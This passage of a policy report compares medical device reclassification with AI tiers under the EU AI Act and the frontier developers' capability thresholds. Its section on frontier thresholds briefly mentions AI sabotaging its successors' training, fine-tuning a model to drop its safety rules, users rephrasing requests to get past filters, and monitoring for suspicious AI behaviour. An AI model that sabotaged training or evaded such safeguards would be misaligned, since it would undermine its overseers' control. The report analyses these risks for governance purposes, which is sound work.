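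Companies were selling many more of these devices, which could explain the increase even if each device was just as safe. Rogers could not adjust for use because too few of these types matched a procedure in the insurance data, so the results don't show whether the risk to each patient changed.

In a rough cost-benefit calculation, Rogers estimates about one extra death a year for each device type moved from Class III to Class II, with a range from slightly fewer deaths to 2.4 more. Rogers values the deaths and hospitalisations at $10.9 million and the new patents at $32 million. A regulator might accept that exchange, but the calculation doesn't show that moving devices to Class II is harmless.

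For the moves from Class II to Class I, Rogers reports 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations than the comparison groups would predict. Reports rose in the comparison group and did not rise as much in the device types moved to a lower class. The drop of 1.8 a year in the table is therefore relative to the comparison group, since hospitalisations could not actually fall that much from a starting level of 0.14.

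Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution offered an explanation in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, which discusses an earlier version of the study. He points out that the FDA's injury database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these device types moved to Class I. Before then, the database held so few reports that similar trends in the two groups meant little. If manufacturers' reports then added more to the count for one group than for the other, the difference would look like a change in safety.

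In the 2025 version, serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell relative to the comparison group, as did injuries per procedure for the 15 device types with usable data. Starting roughly seven years after the move, recalls were about half as common. These results make it less likely that reporting errors alone explain the findings, but the recall data begin only in 2000, so they cannot show whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the move.

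We can reasonably conclude that moving these device types to Class I did no detectable harm, but the claim that it made them much safer is less certain.

### Liability as a substitute for review

Rogers attributes the improvement to makers' greater fear of lawsuits. A PMA protects a maker from many claims under state law, as *Riegel v. Medtronic* confirmed in 2008. In the early 1990s, many courts also gave this protection, called preemption, to devices cleared through 510(k), but Class I devices did not have it. A maker whose device moved from Class II to Class I therefore no longer needed a review but lost a defence in court. A move from Class III to Class II left the defence in place, so makers of those devices faced no similar pressure to make them safer.

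If this is right, large companies should have responded more than small ones, because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying. Large companies did respond more. They became more than 150% more likely to file at least one patent that mentioned safety, and serious injuries from small companies' devices fell less.

Rogers also looked at 2015, when the FDA ended 510(k) review for more than 200 additional Class II device types. Most of their makers could already be sued, because *Medtronic v. Lohr* had weakened the protection for 510(k) devices in 1996. Serious injuries did not change. Rogers concludes that liability, not competition or new technology, had made the earlier devices safer.

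The 2015 result fits Fiedler's explanation equally well. The database did not start to include a new kind of report that year, so a decline caused by reporting would not have appeared either. The date of *Lohr* is also a problem for Rogers's explanation. The ruling came in the same year as the first moves to Class I, so makers of similar devices that stayed in Class II lost much of their protection at about the same time. Liability may well encourage safety, but we cannot tell from this evidence how much of the change it explains.

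The 2015 moves are still good evidence for lowering the class of simple devices. The FDA stopped requiring a review for more than 200 device types, and neither injuries nor recalls rose noticeably. The number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

Rogers suggests requiring small makers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would check their safety practices and charge more for risky products. The coverage would help compensate injured patients. But an insurer needs a record of past failures to set a price, and a new kind of product doesn't have one.

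### How old is old enough?

Rogers also asks whether lowering a class is safer for older technology. For each device type, Rogers estimated how the share of injury reports that were serious changed after the move to a lower class, and compared this change with the type's age. Age is counted from the type's first published study, patent or FDA submission. The estimated effect on safety improved with age, going from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II and at about 63 years for moves from Class II to Class I.

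More than 80% of today's Class III device types are over 30 years old, which Rogers takes as a sign that many could move to a lower class. The 30-year threshold is too rough to support that, because it comes from a line fitted to 25 device types, including some that companies had petitioned to lower. For moves to Class I, the link with age is weak and disappears when injuries are measured another way.

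The age of a type of device is also a poor guide to how much is known about it. Metal-on-metal hips and surgical mesh would both have passed a 30-year test, even though the ASR hip's design and the vaginal use of mesh were new.

### Types the FDA already thought safe

The FDA did not choose these types at random. For the 1998 list it required that:

- nobody had reported a death from the device in earlier years;
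- the features that made it safe and effective were well understood;
- users could easily notice changes to the device, or the changes were unlikely to add risk;
- changes were unlikely to turn it into a new type of device.

The types that moved from Class III to Class II had also built up years of evidence, and none of them was life-sustaining. Rogers accepts that the results apply only to types like these. Fiedler thinks the Class III findings probably do not extend to the rest of that class, because the types the FDA lowered were so different from those it left there. Fiedler also asks why the FDA treated the Class II types differently from their supposed matches if the two groups were really alike. Fiedler still considers the effect on patents and new competitors an important finding.

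A product whose failures are still being discovered would not meet the 1998 conditions. An AI device that its maker keeps retraining would have trouble meeting the third, because a doctor can't easily see what has changed. Rogers expects early reclassification to encourage innovation but raise risk, since neither the maker nor the regulator yet knows which failures to guard against. Lawsuits are a weak substitute at that stage, because patients cannot sue over an injury that nobody has connected with the product.

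Such a product should start in a higher class, as long as that class produces evidence. Makers of daily-wear contact lenses, for example, had to obtain PMAs, and the data in those applications later gave the FDA grounds to move the lenses to Class II. Metal-on-metal hips spent 28 years in Class III without PMAs and produced no comparable data.

Keeping a product in the higher class for too long also has drawbacks. The FDA took about ten years to announce the lower class for daily-wear lenses, partly because it could not publicly use the key data, which were in confidential applications. A regulator can avoid some of that delay by deciding at the start what evidence would justify a lower class and requiring makers to publish that evidence.

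## The EU AI Act: tiers set by purpose, with a separate tier for powerful models

The EU modelled its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, on its laws for physical products. Like the EU's medical device rules, the Act uses intended purpose, notified bodies and the CE mark. An AI model is a trained network, and an AI system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that reads scans. Because one model can run inside thousands of different products, the Act has two kinds of tier. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

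Systems fall into four tiers:

| Tier | Example | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | App for making nude images of real people without their consent | Nobody may sell it or use it for this |
| High-risk | Software that ranks job applicants | Risk management, checks on data, documentation, human oversight, registration |
| Transparency | Customer service chatbot | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
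| Everything else | Spam filter | No duties specific to the tier |

The most powerful models have a tier of their own, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The four questions that apply to any device class have different answers for high-risk systems and for these models:

| Question | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the tier? | Usually the provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market | The provider notifies the Commission, which can also designate a model itself |
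| On what description? | The purpose the provider states | Capability, presumed from the computation used in training |
| What triggers a review? | An unplanned change, a new purpose or a change to the law's list of uses | A notification, an expert panel's alert or a provider's request |
| What about existing products? | Mostly exempt until their design changes significantly | Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

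### Two routes to high risk

One way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through EU product law. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must be a product covered by one of the laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. The listed laws include those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

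In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and clarified what counts as a safety component. An AI feature that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not count unless its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. For example, a feature that organizes a scanner's appointment list would stay out of the high-risk tier, but one that sets the radiation dose would be in it.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses that are high-risk whatever product they appear in. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the list covers eight areas, which are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

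High-risk AI systems get less outside review than readers might expect from the label. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's usual assessment. Among the uses listed in Annex III, notified bodies currently handle only biometric systems, according to the amending regulation published on EUR-Lex. The provider of software that ranks job applicants or grades exams assesses its own system, writes the documentation and signs a declaration. This process is closer to that for a Class I medical device, with a lot more paperwork, than to that for Class IIa.

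The Commission had to publish guidelines on these rules by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and issued a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), Jones Day expects national authorities to use the guidelines as a benchmark, although they are not binding. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page later gave the date as 23 July. As of early December, the guidelines still appeared to be a draft.

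According to Cuatrecasas, an AI system can be high-risk under the draft guidelines even if a human is involved, because only its intended purpose counts. This is stricter than COCIR's test for medical software, and the Therac-25 is a good reason to prefer it when first deciding a system's tier.

### When a device's class falls, its AI tier can fall too

The product route links the AI Act's high-risk tier to the medical device classes. It applies only to products that need outside review, so AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk from Class IIa up but usually not in Class I.

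An AI program that predicts migraines and helps a doctor choose treatment is in Class IIa under the current Rule 11, and therefore also high-risk under the AI Act. Under one reading of the Commission's proposed rule, it would move to Class I, even though neither the program nor its patients had changed. The company selling it would no longer need a notified body, or have to meet the AI Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

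Linking the AI Act to the device rules makes sense because legislators have already judged which devices are dangerous enough to need an outside review, and a second judgement under the AI Act could contradict the first. But device classes mostly reflect how badly a patient could be hurt, while the AI Act also covers discrimination and other violations of fundamental rights. A migraine program that works poorly for women might do little physical harm in any single case and still be the kind of system the AI Act was meant to regulate.

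The link also makes under-classification more serious, because one mistake about the device class now removes two sets of safeguards. And it gives makers a second reason to argue for Class I.

Annex III makes some medical systems high-risk that otherwise would not be. Its entry on essential services includes systems for sorting emergency patients by urgency, so a triage program for a hospital's emergency department would be high-risk even if it were in Class I. Annex III does not list most other medical uses.

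The Act could also stop applying directly to AI in higher-class devices. Its requirements apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices. For products under Section B, the EU instead writes similar requirements into each product's own law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament wanted to move every product law into Section B, but the final text moved only machinery. The Commission's December 2025 proposal on medical devices would move medical devices there too.

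The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where device makers can skip an AI Act requirement because device law already gives equal or better protection. These exemptions would remove duplicate work regardless of a device's class, so they are a better way to reduce the burden on device makers than moving devices to Class I.

### An exemption that providers assess for themselves

A system with an Annex III use can still escape the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 6(3) allows this if the system is meant to do one of the following:

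- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and show it to the authorities if they ask, but it does not need their approval.

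The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. The exemption therefore excludes most tools that score or rank individuals. This limit is the most valuable part of the article, because without it the provider of almost any ranking tool could say that the tool only does preparatory work for a human decision.

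The last item on the list is the easiest to interpret too broadly. A program that summarises asylum applications for an official might look preparatory, but it can in effect help to decide a case. If the summary leaves out a threat the applicant described, the official may never learn of it.

Providers that use the exemption must also register the system in a public EU database. The 2026 amendments kept this duty but removed the requirements to list the countries where the system is available and to give a short summary of the grounds for treating it as low-risk. Providers must still name themselves and the system, describe its intended purpose, and state which of the four conditions they rely on.

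Even the shortened entry reveals more than an American device maker's letter to file, because a journalist or a rival can see that a system exists and that its provider considers it exempt. But only the authorities can now check the provider's reasoning, which was the part most likely to expose a weak claim. The saving to companies must be small, since they still have to write the full assessment.

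### What reopens a classification

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". In the amended Act, reproduced in full in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this means a change after the system goes on sale that the provider did not plan in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose.

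If an AI system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its provider can describe expected changes in the technical documentation and make them later without a new assessment. Unlike an FDA change control plan, this description needs no outside approval for most Annex III systems.

Unexpected abilities fit this definition badly. Suppose the provider of a program that ranks job applicants replaces its model with a larger one, and the new model turns out to be able to guess from gaps in a CV which women have had children. The intended purpose has not changed, so whether the change counts as substantial depends on whether it affects compliance, for example with the rules on bias. The provider makes that judgement first, and it has to look for the ability before it can do so.

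As a second safeguard, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life, which includes evaluating new risks that show up in data from actual use. This could catch the problem with the CVs even if the provider did not count the new model as a substantial modification. But providers of systems outside the high-risk tier have no such duty, so the Act requires checks for new risks mainly in systems already classified as high-risk.

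Someone other than the provider can also change a system's tier. Under Article 25 (see the European Commission's *Article 25* page), a company that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The same applies to a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. United States device law has no equivalent for off-label use, so a surgeon who cut hernia mesh to fit the vagina did not take on the manufacturer's obligations.

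Finally, the Commission can change the list in Annex III. It can add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already listed. When assessing the risk, it must consider how widely people use such systems, what harm they have already done, and whether a person can override them. It can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a change, which they can extend by another three.

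This procedure could be far quicker than the 28 years it took to settle the status of metal-on-metal hips, and it takes account of actual use, which the provider's own classification does not. But the Commission cannot add a ninth area. If companion chatbots were found to harm people, for example, creating a high-risk category for them would probably require new legislation.

### The tier for powerful models

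The Act classifies general-purpose models by what they can do, because they have no single purpose. A model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Capability is hard to measure, so a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

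The process has four steps:

1. **Notification.** The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company plans its training runs in advance, so it may have to notify before the model is finished.
2. **Rebuttal.** The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the tier.
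3. **Designation.** The Commission can put a model below the threshold into the tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size and training data, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes a large effect on the market once a model is available to 10,000 business users in the EU.
4. **Reassessment.** A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask it to reconsider after six months.

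Providers of models in this tier must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These rules took effect on 2 August 2025 (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER V*). In late November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

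The tier for powerful models has no subdivisions, so a model trained with a hundred times the threshold amount of compute is in the same tier as one just over the threshold. Medical devices that need an outside review, by contrast, are divided into three classes.

Because the definition compares a model with its rivals, a model could also leave the tier while remaining just as dangerous. Medical regulators do not lower a pacemaker's class when a more powerful one appears, but the Commission must update the AI Act's thresholds to reflect the state of the art. If it raised the compute threshold as the best models improved, a model that could help someone make a weapon might drop out of the tier simply because newer models were better at it.

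### What training compute misses

A rule of thumb for estimating training compute is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24

Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. If it then uses another 3 × 10^23 operations to teach the model to reason and follow instructions, the total rises to 9.3 × 10^24. The extra training may change the model's abilities a great deal, but it raises the total by only about 3%, so the presumption still doesn't apply.

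Some improvements need no training, so they don't add to the training total. The company could connect the model to a search engine, let it run code, or have many copies work together. It could also let the model make more attempts at each problem. Suppose the model solves a certain problem one time in ten, and a program can check its answers. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

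The rules can also miss changes that other companies make to a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, and training a model to ignore its safety rules takes far less.

The threshold still has advantages. A company knows the figure before release and cannot easily dispute it, and no test has to be ready in time. It works for deciding which models deserve attention first, much as the automatic Class III rule does for new types of device in the United States.

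The Act is weaker at handling models that change after they are first classified. The Commission can designate a model that has grown more capable, and the criteria in Annex XIII cover tools and autonomy. But someone has to notice the change and report it, and the provider, who is best placed to notice, has the least reason to do so. This matters less for models already in the tier, because their providers must keep assessing risks. The more likely gap is a model that starts below the threshold and becomes dangerous through improvements that take little compute.

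### Later dates and exempt systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. With a few days to go, the EU postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Amended date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The reasons for the postponement resemble those for the delays to Europe's device regulation. The technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready in time. The Commission had wanted the rules to start once it found that the standards were ready, or by a final deadline at the latest. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The FDA's open-ended promise to deal with the old Class III devices suggests that they were right, though they could still vote for another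 postponement.

Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The amendments make clear that a provider that lawfully sells even one copy before that date can go on selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

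Unlike the EU's exemption for older medical software, this one has no end date for private users. A company could sell one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years. Evidence that the tool treated applicants unfairly would not end the exemption, because only a significant change in design does that. The provider would therefore have a reason not to fix the problem if the repair required such a change.

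In practice, many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long. The rule mostly rewards providers that leave their systems alone.

### A chatbot that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for ten jobs. It subscribes to a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to score every CV out of 100 and pass the top 40 to a manager.

This use is high-risk because Annex III covers systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The employer cannot use the exemption, because scoring people on their likely job performance is profiling. The manager's involvement does not make the use exempt either, and nobody looks at the other 360 applications.

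Other uses of the same chatbot in the same office could have different results:

| What the chatbot does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Drafts the text of the job advertisement | Not high-risk |
| Puts all applications into one format without judging them | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Compares the manager's finished decisions with earlier ones | Exempt if it does not evaluate the applicants |
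| Scores the applicants | High-risk |

It is harder to say who has to comply, because that depends on how the chatbot company describes its product. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* page starts from the purpose the provider specifies. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), if a provider does not clearly exclude high-risk uses of a general-purpose system, the draft guidelines may treat them as part of its intended purpose.

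| How the chatbot company treats hiring | Provider of the high-risk system | Help the company owes under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Advertises the chatbot for it | The company | None, since it has the provider's duties itself |
| Does not mention it | Possibly the company, otherwise the employer | Documents, known faults and access for testing, if the employer is the provider |
| Clearly rules out high-risk uses | The employer | None |

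Most chatbot companies will prefer the last row. A sentence in the instructions ruling out hiring keeps the company out of the high-risk tier and frees it from having to help the employer. That sentence has to be consistent with the company's other published material, because the Act's definition of intended purpose includes sales material. A company that ruled out hiring in its terms and then ran an advertisement featuring a satisfied recruiter would undermine the exclusion.

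The employer in the last row has a provider's duties, so it must document how the system works and examine it for bias, but it did not train the model and cannot inspect the data. It could ask for a written agreement, because Article 25(4) requires the supplier of an AI system or model used in a high-risk system to agree on the information and help it will give. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that ruled out high-risk uses, and the 2026 amendments added fines for breaking it. It is unclear how this fits with the exception in Article 25(2). A chatbot company would probably argue that it never agreed to supply a hiring system.

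Even so, placing the duty on the employer is better than leaving it with nobody. The employer chose the use, knows about it and can stop it. A large employer may instead buy a tool built for hiring, whose provider has already done the compliance work. A small employer may not realise that it has become a provider, and since the chatbot was never registered for hiring, the authorities may not realise it either.

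Whether the rules apply also depends on when the employer began screening. If the employer is a private company and began in 2026, it would probably be exempt after December 2027 until the system's design changed significantly. That could happen when the chatbot company replaces the underlying model, perhaps without the employer noticing. If the employer began in March 2028, the rules would apply at once. The chatbot was on the market earlier, but it was not a high-risk system then.

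The EU already has one rule that providers cannot avoid by adding a disclaimer. Since 2 December 2026, the ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent has covered general systems as well as apps built for the purpose. A provider breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. A similar test for hiring would require a chatbot company either to make its product suitable for screening applicants or to take reasonable steps to stop the product from screening them. This would be harder to enforce because a request to score a CV looks much like a request to improve one, although the company can see far more of these requests than any regulator can.

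## Frontier developers' capability thresholds and the US release framework

The EU presumes that a model is powerful if its training took enough computation. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, instead test what a model can do. They compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they have said they will strengthen their safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish their thresholds in a safety framework.

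A capability threshold applies regardless of a model's intended use. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon crosses the threshold even if its developer sells it for writing code, so the developer cannot avoid the tier by changing the stated use. But the developer has to test what the model can do, and tests can miss capabilities. The thresholds also cover only the most severe harms, so a chatbot that gave thousands of patients poor medical advice would not reach any of them.

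### Three frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- **Known weapons.** The model could significantly help people with a basic science education to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- **New weapons.** The model could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
- **Sabotage.** AI systems have enough access and independence that they could plausibly do lasting damage, for example by tampering with the training of their successors.
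- **Automated research.** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI has doubled the pace of AI progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for similar risks.

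| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| What counts | Tests, expert judgement and, for automated research, forecasts | Tests and expert judgement | Early-warning tests and a wider risk assessment |
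| When the company looks again | Every three to six months, and for a much more capable model | When new data appear | Throughout the model's life |
| What follows | Filters, limits on access and protection against theft; for automated research, close monitoring of its own AI work | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) | Safeguards, and a safety case before wide release |

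OpenAI sets two capability levels in each risk area. In its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical means it could open new ones. The required safeguards also depend on the area. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology requires protection against both theft and misuse, while one in AI self-improvement requires only protection against theft. The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for Critical models.

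At all three companies, people inside the company make the final decision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before the model is widely released, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the company's new "tracked" capability levels and stronger security standard, but calls the governance section thin and criticizes the company's continued reliance on its own judgement.

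### Precaution in 2025, and a weaker promise in 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it had not established that it had. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force that month allowed a release if the model was far enough below the thresholds or if the stricter safeguards were in place. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology on similar grounds. Both companies chose the stricter category when they were uncertain, much as a new type of medical device starts in Class III.

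By February 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

Anthropic also rewrote its policy that month. It had previously committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about this is better than keeping commitments that a company won't honour, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

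Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company may not make the world safer. But the new policy makes Anthropic's tiers much weaker than device classes. A pacemaker manufacturer cannot skip premarket approval just because a rival might, and it doesn't need to, because the FDA holds the rival to the same rule. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold if the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors, or if all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match.

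OpenAI made another precautionary classification in August 2026, this time at a higher level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI published this the day after reaching the conclusion, far faster than any device regulator. However, the 2025 framework did not make clear which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model.

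### Abilities that appear after the test

A model can become more capable after its developer has set its tier, through further training, new tools or a better prompt, such as one that tells it to reason step by step. A test therefore measures the model together with the prompts and tools the testers gave it.

Small improvements in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase its success on long tasks. Suppose a dangerous task has 30 steps, and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If one mistake ruins the result, the model completes the task 0.9^30, or about 4%, of the time. If a better prompt raises its reliability to 98% per step, the model completes the task 0.98^30, or about 55%, of the time. The developer may have tested the model with the first prompt and put it below the threshold.

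Anthropic has made this kind of mistake on a smaller scale. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, it admitted that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and counting the best answer. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated a model.

Each company deals with later improvements differently:

- **Anthropic** used to repeat its full tests after a set amount of progress. From October 2024 the trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computation with efficiency, or six months of improvements made after training. The limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this rushed its testers. The current policy has no such trigger. Anthropic instead publishes a risk report on all its released models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable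 one.
- **OpenAI** built up its automated tests because companies increasingly improve models without retraining them fully. It can also reopen an assessment when new data appear. The framework applies to significant changes in how an existing model is deployed too, such as letting customers fine-tune it.
- **Google DeepMind** aims to detect dangerous abilities throughout a model's life, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, which leaves some room for error.

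Anthropic's current rules are clearer about new models than about new tools. If Anthropic connected an existing model to laboratory software, the change might not count as releasing a more capable model, because the model itself would be the same. The next regular report should cover the change, but that report could be six months away.

None of the companies can test their models with every tool that customers will build. The best substitute is to test a model with the strongest tools its users are likely to have and leave a safety margin. Anthropic once aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, but dropped the figure because it could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. This leaves outsiders with no number to check.

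### One model sold as two

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

The company had first tried this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure.

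Medical software can get a lower safety class because of a safeguard outside it, and Fable gets wider access for a similar reason. This makes sense because the danger of answering a question depends partly on who is asking. A hospital's security team needs to know how an attacker could break into its network, and a blanket refusal would leave the team worse off.

But the filters are less dependable than a flow limiter on an infusion pump, because a determined user may find a phrasing they miss. They also protect only against people who use the model through Anthropic's service. Because Fable and Mythos are the same model underneath, anyone who stole it would have its full abilities without the filters, so Anthropic has to guard it against theft as the more dangerous version requires. The filters also don't address the automated research threshold, which concerns what Anthropic's own staff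 do with the model.

### A threshold met on a forecast

Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of AI progress as one year bringing as much progress as two years would have brought before AI contributed much to research. For the threshold to be met, the company must "observe or expect" this doubling. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

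Anthropic added to this definition on 8 July 2026. The threshold would no longer count as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. That is reasonable, but its August risk report assessed the company's position as of a date one week after the change. The FDA would have had to publish a proposal and take comments before changing a device class in this way. Anthropic had to publish the change, but needed only its board's approval after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

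The August report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private report's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private report also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

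METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), they also considered the public report an understatement. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

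The gap between 1.97 and 2 is small. In the policy's own example, a normal year multiplies "effective" scale by 9, so a year at twice the pace multiplies it by 81, and a year at 1.97 times the pace by about 76. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR later estimated the October figure at roughly 2, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, which corresponds to multiplying effective scale by about 17 to 729. Given that uncertainty, readers could learn from "less than 2" which side of 2 Anthropic had chosen, but not how close to 2 the company was.

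Anthropic's position then changed quickly. On 2 November, when it was about to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

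These statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall progress. Counting forecasts is also sensible, because benchmarks can show a faster trend only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had missed a past acceleration until afterwards. Device regulators usually waited for injuries or registry data, and by the time these appeared for the ASR hip, tens of thousands of patients already had the implant.

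The disadvantage is that outsiders cannot check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because it could help other developers speed up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view and had not seen the redacted material.

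Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. At this stage, it plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, and use AI systems to search those logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also plans to have outsiders review its reports, but this is a firm requirement only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold. The requirement may not apply yet if the company as a whole has met the threshold but no current model has. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

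### Who can contest a developer's own classification

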